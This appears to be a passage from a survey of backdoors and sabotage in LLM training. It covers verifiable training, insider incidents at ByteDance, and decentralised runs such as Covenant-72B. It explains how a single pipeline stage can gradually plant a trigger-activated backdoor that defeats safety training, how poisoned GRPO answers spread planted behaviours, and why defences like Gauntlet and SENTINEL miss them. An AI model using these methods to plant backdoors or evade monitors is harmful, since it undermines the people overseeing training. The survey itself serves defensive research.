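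Suppose the correct answer for any input x is 3x, but a backdoored model returns 0 when x is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 can draw a random number, say 5, and ask the model about 5 and 12 (7 + 5). The model returns 15 and 36, and the difference is 21, the correct answer. The attacker can't prepare for this because they don't know which number the user will draw. If the model is wrong on a few other inputs, the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

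The defence doesn't need access to the model's code or parameters, but it depends on the correct answers following a suitable pattern. Multiples of 3 follow one, but nobody knows a rule for recovering one photograph's label from the labels of random photographs.

The 2022 paper also analysed adding random noise to each input before the model processes it, which can disrupt the small input changes that activate a backdoor. The user has to know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and adding enough noise to disrupt those may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

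### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of alleged insider interference with training involved Tian Keyu, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In an internal memo described in Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, ByteDance alleged that Tian was unhappy with how it allocated resources and deliberately tampered with code in June and July 2024, disrupting a research project's training. The company dismissed him in August and later sued him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

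According to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*, online rumours claimed that the incident involved more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of millions or tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, nevertheless stated $10 million in damage as fact in its headline. NDTV also describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models. ByteDance's statement, quoted in Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks*, denied that the incident had affected its large models or commercial projects.

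The court found that Tian had breached his contract, a narrower finding than the sabotage ByteDance had alleged. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought, and he also lost all his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report of October 2026. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and said that doing so was wrong.

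Even on ByteDance's account, this was sabotage, an attack on availability, and nobody alleged that Tian had planted a behaviour in a model. The same is true of a criminal case in Beijing, described in 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). An engineer deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training material and model files over 17 hours before anyone stopped the deletion. Prosecutors said he wanted the storage space for someone else's models. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison.

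### Checking the code

The simplest protection is for a second person to read every change before it reaches the training code. A reviewer who understands the loss calculation can see an extra term in it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2020 that manual review was the only defence open-source training frameworks had against malicious code. But a large project depends on many outside libraries, and few teams read all of them.

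Code review also has the limit that it covers only the source code, while machines run a program built from it. With reproducible builds, several people independently build the program from the same source and check that the resulting files are identical. A difference suggests someone tampered with a build. Identical files show that the program matches the source, but not that the source is harmless or that the machines ran that program.

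### Repeating the calculation

Someone else can check for tampering by repeating the training and comparing the results. The second run must use independently checked code, because an altered library would produce the same false gradients in both runs. Repeating the full training run roughly doubles the computation required.

Checking a random sample of training steps takes less compute than checking every step. If an attacker alters 1% of the steps, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the attacker alters a single step out of 100,000, 1,000 checks have only a 1% chance of finding it. Some projects that train models over the internet use verifier machines to repeat part of other machines' work.

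Two training runs can also give different results without any tampering, because computers round numbers during arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 1,001. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. The checker must either make all machines calculate identically or tolerate some difference.

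Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), tolerates a difference. The trainer keeps a log of intermediate versions of the model, the examples used between them, signatures of those examples, and the training settings. The checker starts from one logged version, repeats the training up to the next and measures how far apart the results are. In the definition given in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), every step of a valid log must satisfy

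distance between the logged and the recomputed model ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. Checking should ideally cost less than training, and it does if the checker repeats only some of the steps. The log itself can be large. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 1,000 saved versions take up 14 terabytes.

An attacker can also exploit the tolerance, because pushes small enough to pass the check can add up over many steps, as they can under clipping. A trainer may also be able to fake the log, since *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes ways to produce false logs that pass verification.

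*Verde* (2025) removes the need for a tolerance with RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of arithmetic so that different machines produce identical results. Several trainers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first point of disagreement and recomputes only that part. The referee can find this point by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, so about 20 comparisons are enough for a million steps. The referee therefore does little computation, but the customer has to pay for at least two full training runs.

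*Verde*'s guarantee requires at least one honest trainer. The paper notes that the trainers must be unlikely to collude or share a fault, as they might if they rented machines in the same data centre. An altered software library that all the trainers use creates the same problem, because their results will match and the referee will have no dispute to settle.

### Proving that the calculation was correct

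Cryptographic proofs don't require a second trainer. The trainer produces a proof that it ran the agreed program correctly, and the customer can check this proof with much less work than the training took. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the training data secret. However, Goldwasser and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that producing such a proof takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. For a large model, that could be far more work than the second run that *Verde* needs.

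A proof of correct arithmetic is also not enough if the trainer chose the random numbers, because Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor is planted through those numbers while the trainer follows the agreed method exactly. They suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together. In a simple version of the last idea, three servers each commit to a secret digit, then reveal it, and the last digit of the sum is the result. If they reveal 7, 2 and 6, the sum is 15 and the result is 5. The result is random as long as at least one server chose its digit at random and no server could change its digit after seeing the others.

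All of this suits a customer who knows exactly which program to run and only needs someone else's computers. A bank that also relies on the company to design the training method has no agreed program to check the run against. Goldwasser and colleagues considered that case much harder and left it to future work.

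## Language models trained by many parties over the internet

Repeating a calculation or proving it correct can verify a participant's work only if everyone has agreed on the program. Organisers of open training projects often don't want to fix the program, because participants may find better ways to train. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues therefore judged each update by its effect on the model. Their system, Gauntlet, later selected the updates for Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with enough hardware could help train.

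### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. At least 70 participants contributed over ordinary internet connections, without needing approval. Each needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs.

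In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes on their own machines and uploaded a pseudo-gradient. They sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries, rounded to two bits each, and carried the rest over to the next round. This made the uploads more than 146 times smaller, so exchanging them took about 70 seconds.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

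On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these updates went into the shared model. One malicious participant would therefore contribute about 6% of the combined update, hundreds of times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phone apps. The hardware requirement makes it expensive to run many fake participants, unless they can submit updates without doing the training.

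### How Gauntlet selects updates

A validator, a participant who has put up tokens as a deposit, examines the uploads. It first makes some quick checks, such as whether an update arrived on time, has the right format and comes from an up-to-date copy of the model. It then tests some of the updates on a small amount of text:

loss score = loss before the update − loss after a scaled-down version of the update

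In the one-parameter model from the beginning, w is 1 and the average loss on the two examples is 10. The participant that took two local steps sends −1.28. If the validator applies half of this, w rises to 1.64 and the loss falls to 4.6, so the participant scores 5.4. A participant that sends +1.28 scores −7.4, because w falls to 0.36 and the loss rises to 17.4.

Scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant that always trains the same way. The validator therefore ranks the participants it has just tested and uses the ranking to adjust each participant's long-term rating, much as online games rate players.

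Participants could try to earn tokens by copying someone else's upload or by registering twice and sending the same update under both names. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the training data in every round. The validator calculates one loss score on this portion and another on random data. An update trained on the assigned portion should improve the model more on that portion than on random data, while a copied update gives no such advantage.

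In the 2025 version, the validator records +1 if an update helped more with the assigned data and −1 if it helped more with the random data, and keeps a running average. An honest participant that gets +1 in 80% of tests averages about 0.6, while a copier averages about 0. The validator multiplies this average by the rating to get the participant's overall score.

The participants with the best scores contribute to the shared model, up to 20 of them in Covenant-72B. The system scales their updates relative to the median length and takes a plain average. In the earlier example with ten participants, this would shrink the malicious update from −10.9 to about −0.1. The average would then be about 0.08, still in the right direction.

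A coordinate-wise median would work badly for this kind of training because each participant sends fewer than 2% of the entries, and the median is zero for every entry that fewer than half of the participants send. Lidin and colleagues also argued in 2025 that many of the more sophisticated robust methods slow training down or need much more computation.

### What a loss score can reveal about a backdoor

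For a small step, the loss score is approximately

loss score ≈ β × (h · Δ)

where Δ is the participant's update, h is the gradient of the loss on the validator's text, and β is the factor by which the validator scales the update down. Suppose h is (3, 0). An honest update of (1, 0) then scores 3β, and so does a malicious update of (1, −0.5). If the second parameter matters only for inputs with the trigger, the validator would have to test such inputs to see a difference.

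The loss score can still expose a backdoor that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It also penalises an attacker who uses so much computing power on poisoned examples that little is left for normal training, but the attacker can compensate with more hardware. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a participant that processed twice the standard amount of text clearly outperformed the others. An attacker with that advantage could use part of it to plant a backdoor and still rank well.

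Comparing assigned with random data doesn't help much either, because an attacker can train on its assigned data and on poisoned examples at the same time. In the 2025 version, rewards rise with the square of a participant's score, so someone with ten GPUs earns more by running one strong participant than ten weak ones. This discourages people who want tokens from splitting their GPUs among many participants, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may not care about the money.

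Scaling the updates makes it hard to plant a backdoor in a single round by model replacement. An attacker would have to take part repeatedly. Gauntlet makes this easier than random selection does, because a participant who consistently scores high can contribute to many rounds in a row.

The validator also doesn't test every update it uses. In a 2025 run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, validators compared five participants per round but averaged the updates of the best 15, so they accepted at least ten updates per round based on earlier results and the quick checks. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged that malicious behaviour might go undetected, and that a participant could send one harmful update before its score fell.

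### Reported abuse and later runs

Most of the reported abuse in the Covenant run involved earning rewards without doing the work. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out low-quality updates and some that looked copied. Templar Research's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, describes validators that ran out of memory and participants whose models fell out of sync, but no sabotage. The lack of reported sabotage is weak evidence that nobody planted a backdoor, because the developers judged the model by its loss and by standard benchmarks, and a well-made backdoor would hardly affect either.

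Although participation was open, whoever ran the validator also had a lot of power. In the 2025 version, the validator with the largest deposit chose which participants contributed and supplied the saved model that newcomers started from. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that the developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor after the run, and that Covenant AI's founder accused one of the network's co-founders of trying to regain control of the project.

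The project's successors on the same part of the network, now called Teutonic, planned a model with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model they produced that summer had 8.6 billion. It still averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, while Covenant-72B averaged 57.6%, according to the new model's page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

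Teutonic replaced whole models instead of averaging updates. Participants took the best model so far, trained it however they liked and submitted the result. The new model replaced the old one if its loss on the same test text was convincingly lower, which happened in 203 of 2,163 comparisons between June and August 2026.

This gives an attacker more influence than averaging does, because one winner determines every parameter of the next shared model. The winner had to lower the average loss by more than 0.0015. If a backdoor raised the loss by 5 on one test passage in 100,000, the average would rise by only 0.00005, a thirtieth of that margin. Later winners might erase the backdoor through further training, but the competition did not specifically reward them for doing so.

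### When each machine holds only some of the layers

Every participant in Covenant-72B needed enough hardware to train the whole model. Pipeline parallelism lets people with smaller machines take part, because each machine holds only one stage, a group of consecutive layers. The stages pass activations (intermediate results) forward and gradients back.

Suppose three machines each hold one parameter, a, b or c, and together predict y as a × b × c × x. All three parameters are 1, x is 2 and the correct answer is 6. The model predicts 2, so the error is −4. The last machine sends back a gradient of −8 (2 × −4 × 1), and the middle one multiplies this by 1 and passes on −8. The first machine multiplies that by x and gets −16, so it correctly raises a. If the middle machine sends back +8 instead, the first machine gets +16 and lowers a, even though it followed the procedure exactly.

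The first machine receives no other gradient for the same calculation, so it can't reject the false one by majority vote. The middle machine can also set b to any value, since no other machine holds b. Even when several machines hold copies of the same stage, Krum and the median can compare only their parameter updates, not the activations and gradients that pass between stages.

### A backdoor planted from one stage

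In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that controlling one stage can be enough to plant a backdoor. They split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attacker wanted it to answer dangerous requests, such as how to make malware, whenever they contained a trigger word.

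An attacker in the middle of the pipeline cannot see the users' text or the model's answers, so this one prepared the backdoor in advance on its own copy of the public base model. It trained the copy to answer dangerous requests that contained the trigger and refuse those that didn't, changing only the layers in its own stage. It then calculated how much this had changed the layers' parameters, and gradually added that difference to its stage during the shared training.

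With the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. The share was only 80% to begin with because ordinary fine-tuning, without any attack, left the model willing to answer about a fifth of the dangerous requests. The loss on held-out financial conversations barely changed, so anyone monitoring it would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Earlier attacks on pipelines had only tried to ruin the model, which is much easier to notice.

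Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests. When the attacker had instead added the whole difference at the start, the safety training erased the backdoor. The experiment doesn't show why the gradual version lasted longer. It may be because the other stages could adapt to it, or simply because the attacker added parts of it later, leaving less time for fine-tuning to weaken it.

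The attacker has to know the base model and which stage, or group of layers, it will hold. The base model is hard to keep secret when participants have to run it, and an attacker who doesn't know its stage could prepare a separate backdoor for each possible one. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from a small model with only one machine per stage. If several machines held copies of the stage and averaged them, the honest copies would dilute the attacker's changes.

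### SENTINEL

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. All activations and gradients pass through these verifiers, which look for unusual ones without repeating the calculations. Having a second machine repeat each stage's work would take up half of the available machines.

Each verifier keeps a running average of what the machines in a stage normally send, calculated in the same way as momentum. It then measures how far each machine's message is from this average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It sets the threshold for each measure using the distances of recently accepted messages. Suppose a quarter of these distances were below 0.9, half below 1.0 and three quarters below 1.1. The gap between 0.9 and 1.1 is 0.2. A common statistical rule multiplies this gap by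 1.5, giving 0.3, and flags any distance more than 0.3 from the middle value of 1.0, which means below 0.7 or above 1.3. SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms rare.

A machine can usually exceed a threshold a few times before the verifier bans it, and a long run of normal messages reduces its violation count. This protects honest machines that send one unusual message. When a verifier flags a message, it also alerts the verifiers further along, so that they don't penalise honest machines for processing corrupted activations.

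The main tests used a 600-million-parameter model and 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. The F1 score combines the share of flagged machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that the verifiers flagged, and 100% means they flagged every malicious machine and no others. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| What the attackers did | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
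|---|---|---|---|
| Sent zeros as activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Sent old activations | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Sent random gradients | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Hid noise within the normal spread of gradients | 86–88% | 3.94–3.97 | 4.17–4.22 |
| Reversed the gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Flipped the signs of 1% to 30% of gradient entries | 0% | 3.94–3.99 | 3.93–3.99 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores consistently above 90%, but their results include these zeros. SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have wrecked the model but missed several less harmful ones. It probably missed reversed gradients because gradients from different batches largely cancel out in the running average. If the average is 0.1 and an honest gradient is 2, the honest gradient is 1.9 away from the average and the reversed one is 2.1 away, so distance from the average barely distinguishes them.

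In the largest test, with four billion parameters and 176 machines, SENTINEL's F1 score was 79.6%. Nearly all the machines it flagged were malicious, but it missed about 31% of the attackers. The final loss was still only 0.05 higher than without an attack.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The verifiers are honest.
- Honest participants run the first and last stages.
- All machines behave honestly during a warm-up period, 1,000 steps long in the tests, while the verifiers learn what is normal.
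- Fewer than half the machines in each stage are malicious.

The last assumption, an honest majority in every stage, is harder to meet than an honest majority overall. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved a limit on how many malicious machines a project can tolerate if it assigns machines to stages at random. With 16 stages of 100 machines each, it can tolerate 528 malicious machines out of 1,600 and still have a 95% chance of an honest majority in every stage. With eight machines per stage, as in the main tests, the limit is negative, so it guarantees nothing. If a quarter of those 128 machines were malicious and were assigned to stages at random, attackers would have about an 84% chance of making up at least half of some stage. The tests avoided this by placing exactly two malicious machines in every stage.

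Dolatabadi and colleagues also proved that attackers who stay below a fixed threshold can move the result only a limited distance from where training would otherwise settle. As with the guarantees for robust aggregation, this limit doesn't rule out a backdoor, and the paper lists backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL doesn't address. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues would be especially hard for SENTINEL to detect. With one machine per stage, the running average for the attacker's stage would be computed entirely from the attacker's own messages and would slowly adapt as the backdoor grew.

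Pluralis, the company whose researchers developed SENTINEL, has since used a larger and more varied group of machines. In June 2026, it trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs, including some in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

### Testing adapters by their behaviour

Backdoors can also spread among organisations that fine-tune a language model together without a central server. The organisations usually leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. In each round, every participant sends its adapter to a few neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. If an honest participant's averaged adapter contains part of a backdoor, the participant passes that part on in the next round.

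*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 16 participants, each connected to three others. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. The effect on its neighbours was barely visible for about ten rounds, but by the end they refused 48% to 63% of triggered requests on average. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant refused 78%, although it had never trained on a poisoned example.

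Their defence, CHORUS, tests how a received adapter behaves and doesn't require the receiver to know the attacker's trigger. The receiver picks a test word from an existing list and writes a prompt with a few example questions and answers, one of which pairs that word with a refusal. It then asks a harmless question containing the word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one. All the neighbours that received the adapter run this test and take a majority vote.

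CHORUS also looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The neighbours collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce, then measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt contains it as an example. They compare this gain with the gain for their own adapter:

ratio = gain for the received adapter / gain for the receiver's own adapter

The gain is the average increase in log-probability per token. Suppose an example raises the average log-probability from −3 to −0.5 for the receiver's adapter, a gain of 2.5. A backdoored adapter already gives the phrase a high probability, so its average might rise only from −0.3 to −0.2, a gain of 0.1. The ratio of its gain to the receiver's is then 0.04, whereas two clean adapters would usually have a ratio close to 1. The receiver rejects an adapter whose ratio is very low.

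With CHORUS, the backdoor worked on at most 2.2% of triggered requests among the attacker's neighbours. This was almost as low as when the researchers told each participant which adapters to reject, and a clean model would also have made most of the remaining refusals. On one combination of model and dataset, the vote alone missed about 10% of the attacker's adapters and the phrase test alone missed about 8%, but together they caught all of them.

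The two tests wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. AlignIns, an existing defence that compares the direction and signs of updates, rejected 34% to 37% of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. An honest adapter can easily look unusual when there are only a few neighbours and the data is uneven, so testing behaviour worked much better here than comparing the numbers in the adapters.

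The tests made training three to four times slower, mostly because the participants had to generate so much text. They also require most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, so with three neighbours at most one can be malicious. The main limitation is that Biswas and colleagues built the tests for backdoors that cause refusals, whereas the attack by Ersoy and colleagues makes a model answer requests that it should refuse. A defender would need different tests to detect this attack, and would have to anticipate the behaviour.

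### Sharing answers instead of updates

In reinforcement learning, participants can train together by exchanging text instead of updates or adapters. Each participant has its model answer some questions, shares the answers and trains on everyone's answers. Text is much smaller than an update, which makes this method attractive for training over the internet. Covenant AI, for example, was developing a platform for decentralised reinforcement learning alongside its 72-billion-parameter run, according to Templar Research.

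Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a common form of this training called GRPO. A simple program rewards an answer if it has the right format and reaches the correct result. The training method then compares each reward with those of other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of four answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. Training makes every token in a correct answer more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely. If an attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a correct solution, the other participants' models therefore learn that sentence along with the mathematics.

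This attack is data poisoning, because each honest participant correctly computes its own gradients from the answers it receives. But the attacker can send new data in every round, as in the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues. Clipping updates or combining them more carefully wouldn't help, because participants don't exchange updates.

In the main tests, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The planted behaviours spread quickly:

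| What the attacker planted | Effect on the honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| The phrase "Hail to the Thief" in solutions to maths problems | In almost 100% of answers after about 40 training steps |
| The claim that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | About 90% success |
| A software library chosen by the attacker, in programming answers | More than 50% success |
| Unnecessarily long solutions | Answers more than twice as long |

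The planted phrase appears without a trigger and anyone reading the answers would see it, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The software library is more worrying because it can work harmlessly during training, and the attacker can add malicious code to it once people are using the model.

Blagoev and colleagues proposed two defences. In one, each participant calculates how likely its own model would be to write each token it receives, which exposes sentences the model would rarely produce. This works best when everyone has the same model. In the other, a separate language model reads the answers and rejects suspicious ones. These defences stopped up to 100% of the attacks with planted phrases, false equations or code.

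Neither stopped the attack that made answers longer. The attacker had the shared model answer each question many times and submitted the longest correct solution, so every token was plausible for the model and the reasoning was sound. A limit on length would help, but it would have to suit the task, because some correct answers to hard questions are long.
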